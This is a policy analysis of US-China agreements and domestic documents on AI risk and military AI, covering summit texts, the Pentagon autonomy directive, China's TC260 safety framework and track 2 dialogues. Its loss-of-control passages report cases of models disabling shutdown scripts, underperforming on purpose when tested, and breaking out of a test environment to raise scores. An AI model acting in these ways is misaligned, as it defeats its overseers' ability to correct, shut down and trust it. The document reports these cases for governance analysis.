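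The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, as revised in 2023, requires designers to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt from this review, including supervised ones that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks too large or too fast for people to handle.

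Bessent's third version fits this policy, because American commanders already approve major operations. His first version would go beyond the policy if "involved" meant approving each decision. The Pentagon would then have to change its rules for defensive weapons, and there is no sign that it is doing so.

China has supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but it defines them narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks on these weapons, it described unacceptable systems as lethal, free of human intervention throughout a task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their own abilities beyond what people expect. A weapon that an operator could switch off would not meet that description. China wrote that other autonomous weapons may be acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

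The two policies are worded differently, but neither rules out letting a machine choose a target while a person supervises it. Both are also consistent with the 2019 principles, in which the two governments accepted that humans must remain responsible for the use of weapons. The Shenzhen understanding could therefore restate what each government already says it does. It would go further only if the two sides gave "involved" a stricter meaning than their own rules require.

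### What the two governments have endorsed on military AI

Governments have held three summits on responsible military AI since 2023, the first in The Hague. Around 60 countries endorsed the first summit's call to action, a short, non-binding text that urged countries to use military AI responsibly and in line with international law. It is the only one of the three summits' texts that both the United States and China endorsed.

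At the same summit, the United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that join say they will, among other things, review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also included human control of nuclear weapons decisions, but the November 2023 revision dropped this. More than 50 countries had joined by the end of 2024. China was not among them, perhaps because joining would have meant accepting American leadership on the subject.

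The United States endorsed the blueprint from the Seoul summit in September 2024, but China declined to. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the two governments' positions matched again because neither endorsed the final declaration. Only 35 of the 85 countries present did. The declaration's topics included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command. The US decision fits the Trump administration's wider resistance to international texts on AI.

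In December 2024, both governments supported a UN General Assembly resolution by the Netherlands and South Korea affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking the secretary-general to collect states' views. The United States voted against the follow-up resolution a year later. It also supported the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and opposed the one in 2025. At the end of 2025, it voted against Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command, and China abstained.

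| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action, February 2023 | endorsed | endorsed |
| US political declaration, 2023 | wrote it | had not joined by the end of 2024 |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | endorsed | did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | voted in favor | voted in favor |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | voted against | abstained |
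| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | did not endorse | did not endorse |

China has accepted general texts, such as the Hague call and the 2024 resolution, but not the more detailed ones from Seoul and A Coruña. Before 2025 the United States accepted all of them and tried to recruit other countries. Under Trump it has refused even wording that matches American policy when the text comes from a large international meeting. An unwritten understanding between two presidents avoids both objections because it is general enough for China and involves no other country.

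The record also gives some reason to take Bessent seriously. Both governments have repeatedly accepted, in some form, that people must be accountable for the use of force, and neither has ever defended letting a machine start a war by itself. It would have been easy for Trump and Xi to agree on that much. There is much less reason to expect agreement on details, because one government or the other has stayed out each time a text has become more specific.

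### What is due next

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade may take up much of the meeting. They still have to finish a set of tariff cuts and decide what to do about the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027, according to Ng. But the two governments could also easily settle whether the understanding exists by publishing the same sentence about human involvement, as they did with the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons.

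The action plan for "constructive strategic stability", which both sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up, could also include it. That would have the advantage of making officials choose between Bessent's three versions when they negotiate the text. China has not said what the plan will cover or when it will be ready.

The two militaries are better placed than the Treasury to work out the details. On November 2 and 3, they held the fourth meeting of their working group on crisis communication and prevention in Washington and discussed how to avoid misunderstandings and misjudgments, according to a November 13 briefing by China's defense ministry (国防部, 2026). The ministry did not mention AI. When a reporter asked about possible visits to China by the US defense secretary and the head of US forces in the Pacific, the spokesperson said only that the two defense departments were in touch about exchanges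 at various levels. If those visits take place, the two sides could start with a case that either navy might face at any time, such as an uncrewed boat that loses contact with its operator near the other side's ships.

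## How deep the agreement goes

Diplomats write shared texts partly to satisfy foreign governments, so these texts are poor evidence of what either government believes about AI. Documents that officials write for their own agencies and companies are better evidence because no foreign government has to approve them. Comparing these documents shows which dangers both governments take seriously at home and where they use the same words for different worries.

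### A comparison of 44 documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese documents with 14 American ones. They left out international declarations to see how each country describes AI to a domestic audience, so their results do not depend on the Bletchley Declaration or any other shared text.

The documents, collected in April 2024, mostly date from 2023 or later. The government documents include regulations, technical standards and executive orders. Another 16 documents come from industry: reports on new models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 13 Chinese papers from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

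The researchers read each document line by line in its original language and marked the passages about a risk or a way of governing AI. They adapted their labels from AGORA, a classification system from Georgetown University, and added a category for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons or evading human oversight. They ended up with 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

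| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | too little information for users; unreliable systems | using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | testing models; simulated attacks on them; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
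| Weak | loss of privacy | risk assessments; disclosure; liability; limits on inputs such as data and computing power; pilot projects |

The two risks with strong overlap concern ordinary product quality. Almost any regulator wants AI systems to work as intended and users to know what they are dealing with, so this overlap is little evidence of agreement about extreme dangers. The weak overlap on limits to inputs is easier to connect with diplomacy, because the dispute over chips is about who may have computing power.

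The moderate rating for dangerous capabilities covers several dangers on which the documents differ. The overlap was closest on chemical and biological weapons, but the two countries approached them differently. Biden's 2023 executive order focused on how much AI would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, tested whether models would produce information on hazardous chemicals, and at first classified this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass such a test by refusing any question that names a poison, and still help a capable chemist who described the same problem in neutral terms.

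Chinese regulators also seemed unsure whether weapons belonged in their rules. In 2024 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a draft safety standard, then removed the passage from a later draft. On cyberattacks, both countries' documents covered using AI to write or run malicious software, but the Americans worried more about helping a rival state. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more discussion of this in the American documents.

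Inferring the two governments' positions from this sample is risky. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, while the US executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American ones, many of them from Biden's order. Much of the study therefore compares Chinese companies with the Biden White House. The researchers included companies because they help write standards and show how regulations work in practice. Alibaba's views on unreliable models are worth reading for that reason, but they don't show what China's foreign ministry would accept in a negotiation.

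The researchers acknowledge that Trump has since rescinded the order. They did not calculate how often different coders gave a passage the same label, so readers cannot tell how much the ratings depend on individual judgment. A passage about a danger does not show that anybody has the money, staff or authority to deal with it.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), an earlier collection of quotations, includes statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of track 2 meetings between scientists. The participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. An auditor could check whether a developer had done so, but no text that the two governments share contains a comparable number.

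### What each government tells its own institutions

China's most detailed official list of AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee TC260 has updated every September since 2024. TC260 published the third version on September 14, 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes the framework to "the Chinese government", which makes it sound more binding than it is. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox", not a new law.

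The framework may still reflect what Chinese officials think. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, argue that the second version was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The regulator released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week. But foreign readers were at least a secondary audience, since TC260 also published an English translation and had presented the first version as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 initiative.

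The nearest American equivalent is the remit of the Commerce Department's testing center. The remit is only a few paragraphs long and appears on a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) page titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST runs the center, which was originally called the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its latest name uses "super intelligence," the administration's preferred term for AI.

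The table compares this remit with the Chinese framework. The entry on biological and chemical weapons comes from the 2025 version of the framework and the others from the 2026 version.

| Danger | China's framework | Remit of the US center |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | terrorists or extremists could use AI to learn how to make them | names biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks to test for |
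| Cyberattacks ordered by people | attackers could carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in everyday language | names cybersecurity as a risk to test for |
| Cyberattacks begun by AI agents | an agent with a legitimate task could break the rules and attack other systems | not named |
| Loss of control | models could refuse to shut down, deceive testers or escape human control | not named |
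| The rival country | export controls could cut off supplies of chips and software | "adversary" systems could contain backdoors or spread foreign influence |

#### Biological and chemical weapons

In 2025 TC260 explained that models learn from broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some models can also look up outside documents while answering a question. Together, these abilities could help extremists or terrorists to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" such weapons, as translated in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). One of the committee's remedies was to keep sensitive material out of the training data. The committee's explanation implies that this would be less effective for models that can look up the same material later.

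The US center concentrates on testing and leads unclassified evaluations of what developers' models can do. It also runs a task force on national security risks, with experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. The task force included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST.

The two governments name the same danger but emphasize different precautions. Officials could usefully compare these precautions, for example by asking whether models trained on filtered data do worse on weapons-related tests. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. China might therefore learn more from such an exchange, which could make Washington less willing to take part.

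#### Cyberattacks

Both governments describe cyberattacks as a present danger. Trump issued an executive order on testing new models in June 2026. Three months later, the Chinese committee TC260 warned in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that defenses based on fixed rules and known samples of malicious code could fail against AI-run attacks.

The two governments disagree more about who the attacker might be. The US center evaluates "adversary" models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and looks for hidden ways into American systems. TC260 names no hostile country in its entries on cyberattacks, but it warns that uneven AI development is upsetting the balance of security in cyberspace. A Chinese official could easily apply that warning to the American lead in AI. An agreement limited to criminals and terrorists, like the protocol Bessent described in May, would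 fit both governments' lists of risks.

#### Loss of control

In 2025, TC260 treated loss of control largely as a future possibility. It wrote that AI might suddenly become more intelligent than expected, copy itself, seek power and end up "vying with humanity for control". It suggested remedies such as circuit breakers and a single emergency stop control. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a law and policy expert at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the inclusion of such extreme risks one of the most important changes in the 2025 version.

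By 2026 TC260 could cite reported cases of models disabling the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performing worse when they noticed they were being tested, and breaking out of a test into real computer systems to improve their scores. The last case closely resembles the July break-in at Hugging Face, although TC260 names no company. The committee also warned that AI systems were beginning to improve themselves, and that their development might exceed people's ability to predict and control it. It called for work on shared principles for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks, using a word that both governments had accepted at Bletchley.

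NIST does not mention loss of control in the center's remit. It tells the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", which could exclude a catastrophe that has never happened. But the center's researchers have published a blog post about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is close to the deception of testers that worries TC260. Specialists in the two countries may be studying the same behavior, the Chinese as a sign that people could lose control of AI and the Americans as a measurement problem.

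In the documents from 2024 and earlier, the Americans said more about loss of control than the Chinese did. By late 2026, the Chinese standards committee was describing it in detail, and the American center's remit did not mention it. This shift is easy to exaggerate, because the remit is only a few paragraphs long and the committee's framework is more than a hundred pages. American companies and independent researchers also still study the problem. But it is hard to argue that China only borrowed the language of human control from Western diplomats, since Chinese officials kept developing it after Washington had largely dropped it.

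Chinese institutions have written about these dangers at length, but they don't necessarily treat them as priorities. In the same framework, TC260 describes promoting AI innovation and development as the first priority. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, another state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report that advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Sheehan and Singer point out that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content.

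### The shared texts against the five tests

The table applies the five tests of depth to the main shared texts. "Yes" means the text clearly passes the test, and "partly" means it passes with a serious reservation.

| Text | Same substance published? | Specific enough to break? | Policy change required? | Mechanism? | Lasted or changed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 principles, June 2019 | Yes. Both accepted one text. | No. Each government decides what risk is unreasonable. | No. Existing policies already fit. | No. Ministers only collected examples. | Partly. They reaffirmed it in 2020, with no known effect. |
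| Principles on autonomous weapons, November 2019 | Yes. Both accepted one text. | Partly. Denying human responsibility would break it. | No. Neither had argued otherwise. | Partly. Experts meet but have made no rules. | Partly. It still stands, but most conduct is secret. |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes. Both signed one text. | No. It mostly recognizes dangers. | No. Each country makes its own policy. | Partly. More summits followed, but their subject changed. | Partly. It helped prompt a Chinese institution, but its warning lapsed. |
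| UN resolutions, March and July 2024 | Yes. Each co-sponsored the other's text. | Partly. One passage on human rights is firm, but nobody judges breaches. | No. The recommendations are optional. | Partly. They led to a UN report and meetings. | Partly. The development language lasted better than US support for UN work. |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Yes. The wording nearly matches. | Partly. An automated launch would break it, but AI advice would not. | No. It fits US policy and all known Chinese policy. | No. The presidents announced no follow-up. | Partly. The US repeated the principle with allies, but China has not repeated it. |
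| APEC initiative, November 2025, and New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes. Both endorsed the same texts. | No. Nearly everything is voluntary. | No. Each keeps its own approach. | Partly. APEC reviews progress, but not on risk. | Too early. |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Yes. Only the name and date differ. | Partly. There is a deadline, but no threshold for a warning. | Partly. Each must be ready to send and receive warnings. | Partly. Nobody has shown that the channel works. | Too early. |
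| Understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | No. Only the US side has described it. | No. "Involved" and "major" have no definition. | Unclear. A narrow reading matches existing policy. | No. Neither side has announced one. | Too early. |

A pass in the first column means less than it seems for a text with dozens of signatories, because there is only one version of it. The test is harder for bilateral agreements, because each government can publish its own version. The Lima and September agreements pass, but the November understanding does not.

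None of the texts clearly required a change of policy. The September agreement comes closest, because a government that promises to warn a rival about incidents needs someone to decide when to warn and whom to call. But if the two governments never use the channel or hold the dialogue, the agreement will be no deeper than the others.

A text's score should not be the only measure of its value. The Lima statement, for example, has no mechanism and required no known change, but it concerns a more dangerous decision than any of the other texts. The US policy behind it has also changed. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump rescinded and replaced Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which had been one basis for the US prohibition on automating the launch decision. The defense act of December 2024 is now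 a firmer basis for keeping people in control, because Congress would have to change it.

### Common ground that the governments have not used

Siddiqui and colleagues argue most clearly that the overlap is real and that the two governments could build on it. Their best evidence is that none of the documents they compared was written jointly. If Chinese and American officials reach similar conclusions about weapons or stolen models while writing for their own institutions, diplomatic politeness cannot explain the similarity. The later Chinese frameworks strengthen this argument, as does the interest of both TC260 and the US center in models that cheat or deceive during tests.

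The researchers recommend that officials discuss which capabilities to test for and what results would be unacceptable, and that a separate group discuss how to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals. They also want technical talks, limited to commercial products, on reliability and simulated attacks. These would let engineers work on less sensitive problems even if the security talks stalled. They cite US-Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety as a precedent, which helped prevent accidental detonations during the Cold War.

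Some Chinese scholars also see misuse by terrorists and criminals as a possible area for cooperation. Xiao and other researchers at Tsinghua University published a report on such misuse in March 2026, after their center discussed it in Munich with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. But one chapter of the report covers differences in how people see the danger, and another is titled with a question about whether China and the United States can contain it.

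Advocates of this view can underestimate how hard it is to turn a shared fear into cooperation. Both governments fear AI-run cyberattacks, for example, but each would also like to know how the other finds flaws in software. A method that helps either country's testers recognize a dangerous model might also help its intelligence agencies build one. The two governments also agree on little about limits to computing power, which are easier to check than most precautions.

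### Words that cost nothing

The Lowy Institute dismissed the Bletchley Declaration as a collection of platitudes, and Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, doubted at the time that cooperation would follow. The record since then gives their skepticism considerable support. Over seven years, neither government is known to have withheld a model, given up a weapon or eased a restriction because of a text they both endorsed. The United States tightened its chip controls two weeks before the Bletchley summit and again in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

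The two governments' guidance to their own institutions also supports the skeptics. NIST instructs the US center to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. TC260 lists export controls among the dangers to AI's supply chain and accuses unnamed countries of maliciously cutting off supplies. Because each government treats part of the other's policy as a risk, a joint promise to reduce AI risks could require them to work against each other.

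In 2024 China stayed out of both Seoul texts, on AI safety and on military AI, before accepting the narrower Lima sentence. If signing such texts had no consequences, both governments should have been willing to sign almost anything. China's choices suggest that its officials read the texts carefully and expected some of the wording to constrain them, or at least to embarrass them later.

The skeptical view also doesn't easily explain why TC260 has gone into more detail each year. Its document is mainly for Chinese developers, so warnings in it about models that disable their own shutdown scripts bring China little diplomatic advantage. Sheehan and Singer take a middle position. They think China still gives development more weight than risk, but may be giving substance to what had been mostly symbolic language by working out technical precautions.

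The evidence suggests that the agreement is narrow. Both governments see a real danger that terrorists or criminals will use AI for weapons or cyberattacks, and both want to test AI systems for this risk. That gives them enough common ground to discuss testing methods, but not to limit what either country may build, because neither government has told its own developers to accept such limits for the other's sake. Both governments joined a warning about loss of control in 2023, but the US has since emphasized it less.

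The next evidence may come from technical standards. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 drafted a plan for standards four months after the first framework, and that some of the resulting rules, on labeling AI-generated content, were in force by autumn 2025. If TC260 now requires Chinese companies to test whether their models resist shutdown, the skeptics will have to explain why China placed this burden on its own industry. They will have the stronger case if the weapons and loss-of-control entries remain guidance while the rules on political content keep growing.

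## What made agreement possible

The two governments failed to agree on several similar occasions, so even this narrow agreement needs explaining. Officials, scholars and participants in unofficial talks have proposed at least eight explanations. Most are compatible with each other, so it helps to look for conditions that were present when the governments agreed and absent when they did not.

### Texts that asked for little

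None of the shared texts is legally binding, so a government could endorse one without risking much. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that before the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, each government already thought it wise to keep people in control of the launch decision, whatever the other did. The two sides therefore had only "the timing and context of the announcement" to negotiate. On this view, governments agree when their existing policies coincide and they see some use in saying so publicly.

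MacCarthy and Schonander call such steps "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, and recommend the same approach for the new AI dialogue.

Vague wording can help when policies differ, because both governments can accept a word such as "trustworthy" and explain it at home in their own way. Drafters can also leave a dispute out. Before the 2026 dialogue, neither government had shown any wish to commit to slowing AI development. The dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no such commitment, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

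### Summits and hosts

Presidents who meet in public want something to announce, and their staffs look for subjects that can provide it. The Carnegie Endowment called the promise made at Woodside in 2023 to hold AI talks a "modest deliverable". Ryan Hass, a former US official who worked on Xi's previous state visit, made a similar point in *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings. He said that Trump and Xi announced the dialogue in May 2026 knowing that they would meet again in September, and had therefore created an expectation of progress by then.

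The summit gave officials a reason to settle on an AI incident alert line within a week, although it did not produce the idea. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on September 21 that Bessent had proposed the system to Chinese officials the day before, and that China had not yet said whether it accepted. US officials announced plans for the line before the presidents met, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Both governments had published terms by Saturday, September 26.

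A third country or the United Nations helped broker the larger texts, so neither rival had to ask the other for a meeting, and each could accept wording without appearing to give in. A 2024 commentary on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, credits discussions at the UN, the G20 and Bletchley, along with unofficial "track 2" talks, with helping to prepare for official dialogue. China also had its own reason to accept invitations. The Carnegie Endowment judges that Beijing backed the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

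The forum also affects what an agreement covers. Before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, the organizers asked governments, companies and others for their priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. A UN process may therefore make agreement easier partly by moving the text away from the most serious dangers.

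### Shared fears and the American lead

Two rivals can promise to act against criminals and terrorists without giving up anything they might use against each other. R. David Edelman, another former US official, told Hass that the unofficial talks they both attend rest on "mutual interest", not trust. His examples were AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes Bessent's proposed protocol as turning the conversation from military and intelligence rivalry toward a "mutually acceptable narrative of shared threat".

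Anthropic's Claude Mythos made this fear more concrete, but China's concerns went beyond criminals. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that China's official response at first treated the model as American hype or a pretext for restricting access. Beijing then began to worry that US companies would build powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. It had some reason to worry. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic was helping selected organizations use Mythos to repair their systems, but none of them was Chinese, and its chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Mythos could therefore give each government a different reason to negotiate.

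Bessent gave another explanation, that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". A country in the lead may worry less that common rules will hold it back, and may expect to write most of them. Bessent also spoke of putting American practices and values into AI models and exporting them. The Fudan scholars doubt the lead was that large. They cite a Stanford University report in which, in March 2026, the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a widely used benchmark.

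A lead can also discourage agreement by making the country that is behind suspicious of any proposed limit, as may have happened in Geneva.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

Some of the governments' ideas may have come from Track 2 dialogues. In these talks, private experts can try out wording that an official could not raise without seeming to offer it. Edelman says the talks leave governments with "total deniability", since they can adopt an idea or ignore it. He adds that officials seldom have time for long dialogues and detailed studies of their own.

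The best-documented series of talks is between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Several members described it at a public event in January 2025, and Brookings published an automated transcript, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The idea arose at a forum Tsinghua hosted in July 2019, when Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the center. The two teams first met that October and had held 11 rounds by January 2025. They met in neutral countries and, during the pandemic, online. Two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the talks.

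Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said that the teams published nothing about it for the first few years so that people could speak more freely. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos, and Meserole considered those on how AI systems fail among the most valuable. A country that believes its rival doesn't understand the technology's faults may expect the rival to rush unsafe systems into service, and may feel pressure to do the same. The memos gave each team evidence that the other knew about the dangers.

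The teams also played through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, wrote scenarios about accidents that either country could have caused, without saying which one had. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, recalled that almost everyone in these discussions stressed the need to keep a human in the loop.

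A shared glossary took longer. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, including "autonomy" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that agencies in each country had already published, without trying to merge them. China Daily quoted Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on the glossary, on its purpose: "It's about understanding why we define things differently." The teams published the glossary in August 2024.

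The evidence linking these talks to an official text is strongest for the Lima statement. In April 2024, seven months before Biden and Xi met in Lima, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams wanted people, not AI systems, to make the final decision on using nuclear weapons and to answer for it. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, later said that the presidents had endorsed this principle. He had been the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, so he had the contacts to pass the idea on. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further, claiming that five years of these talks laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision.

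The order of events fits that claim but doesn't prove it. American officials didn't need to get the idea from the talks, because it was already US policy and Washington had been urging other nuclear powers to adopt it. A year before Lima, experts told Breaking Defense that a US-Chinese agreement on AI might include such a pledge (*Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China*, 2023). The talks are more likely to have mattered in Beijing, where respected Chinese specialists could vouch for the principle after testing it privately. No Chinese official has publicly confirmed this. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, said the talks had built understanding and trust among the experts but that geopolitical tension had limited their progress.

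DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) quotes an anonymous participant as saying that AI probably would not have been among the Woodside summit's seven deliverables without such talks. According to the participant, the subject was so complicated that somebody first had to make officials comfortable recommending it to their leaders. The American team met with Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to report back afterward, so it had a route into government. But the participant had a stake in the talks' success and did not identify any wording that came from them.

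### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers from China, North America and Europe. Four computer scientists started them in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The group had met five times by June 2026. Its statements are usually more demanding than anything the two governments have signed.

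The first statement called for coordinated global action on AI safety, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. It came out shortly before the Bletchley summit, after diplomats had probably done much of their drafting. At the next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that AI developers should not cross. In Venice that September, they worked on how to enforce them. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes their plan for national authorities to register advanced models, report incidents and prepare for emergencies. Developers would also have to show that a model above a certain level of capability was safe before releasing it.

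Zhang said in Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the group's statements in writing policies and regulations. This is the most direct claim of influence, but Zhang is one of the group's founders and did not name a policy. The proposal for incident reporting came two years before the US-Chinese incident channel, but aviation and cybersecurity officials have long reported incidents to one another, so either government could have found the idea elsewhere.

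The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, shows why similar wording is weak evidence of influence. The participants asked states to recognize a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. They warned that non-state actors with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Bessent had described much the same danger in May, about three weeks before Tsinghua published its account. The scientists and officials may simply have been reacting to the same new models.

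OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere also sent people to meet privately with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, summarizing a Financial Times investigation, says that governments knew about the meetings. Nobody has publicly linked the meetings to a particular official text.

### Kissinger's visit to Beijing

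Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had access to Xi, which most track 2 participants lack. They met in Beijing on July 20, 2023. American officials stressed that he had gone of his own accord and did not represent the government, according to the BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties*. Kissinger discussed AI, among other subjects, on the trip, according to officials' accounts summarized in Newser's *Kissinger Gets a Warm Welcome From Xi Jinping*.

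The visit produced no joint text. In October, Kissinger and Allison (2023) asked in *The Path to AI Arms Control* whether AI might let small groups create deadly viruses or weaken nuclear deterrence. Kissinger told Wang Jisi, a Chinese scholar of international relations, that the article would offer advice for the coming summit between Biden and Xi. He also suggested that governments and private institutions in both countries hold talks on AI, and offered to coordinate the American side of the private talks.

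Five weeks later, the presidents agreed at Woodside to hold official talks. In a tribute republished by Peking University, Wang wrote that this progress "should have included the hard work" of Kissinger and his coauthor, the Harvard professor Graham Allison. Wang inferred this from the order of events. Kissinger may have helped persuade Xi that AI was worth discussing at the highest level, but officials were already preparing the summit, and other people were urging them to include AI. Kissinger died two weeks after the summit, before he could organize the private talks he had offered to coordinate.

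### Four agreements and four failures

The table compares four agreements with four cases where the governments did not agree. Each cell gives the answer for the agreement first, then the answer for the failure. "No text" means neither government is known to have proposed a text. The 2025 case is the governments' lack of any official AI dialogue that year.

| Condition | Bletchley / Paris | 2024 UN resolutions / 2026 panel vote | Lima / Geneva | 2026 dialogue / 2025 |
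|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound neither government | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / no text | Yes / no text |
| Fitted both governments' policies | Yes / no | Yes / no | Yes / no | Yes / unclear |
| Loose wording | Yes / yes | Yes / no | Partly / no text | Yes / no text |
| Meeting of the two presidents | No / no | No / no | Yes / no | Yes / yes |
| Third country or UN ran the process | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | No / no | No / no |
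| Prominent fear of criminals or terrorists | Partly / no | Partly / no | No / no | Yes / partly |
| Earlier track 2 work on the subject | Yes / partly | None known / none known | Yes / yes | Yes / yes |
| United States ahead in frontier AI | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / yes |

#### Bletchley and Paris

Britain and France each hosted a summit and offered a loosely worded, non-binding declaration. China signed both, but the United States signed only Britain's. American policy can explain this difference, while the features the two cases shared cannot. The New Delhi declaration supports this explanation, because the Trump administration endorsed it after the drafters left out the subjects it disliked in the Paris text.

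#### The UN resolutions and the panel vote

The US and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions in 2024 but voted on opposite sides when the General Assembly appointed its AI panel in 2026. The UN ran the process each time, so a neutral forum is not enough to produce agreement. Governments could each interpret a word like "trustworthy" in their own way, but the 2026 vote required them to accept or reject a list of 40 experts. Once appointed, those experts would start work whether or not the US government liked their findings. The US may therefore have objected because the panel would have practical effects, as well as because it belonged to the UN.

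#### Lima and Geneva

The two meetings were six months apart, and Biden and Xi were in office for both, so a change of leader cannot explain the different results. But the meetings are not fully comparable, because neither side had planned to issue a joint text in Geneva.

Unofficial "Track 2" talks had preceded both meetings. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) notes that Chinese and Western scientists discussed red lines for AI two months before Geneva, but the official delegations made little use of those discussions. Hass calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* had warned that without common objectives the talks could become a "ritual airing of grievances".

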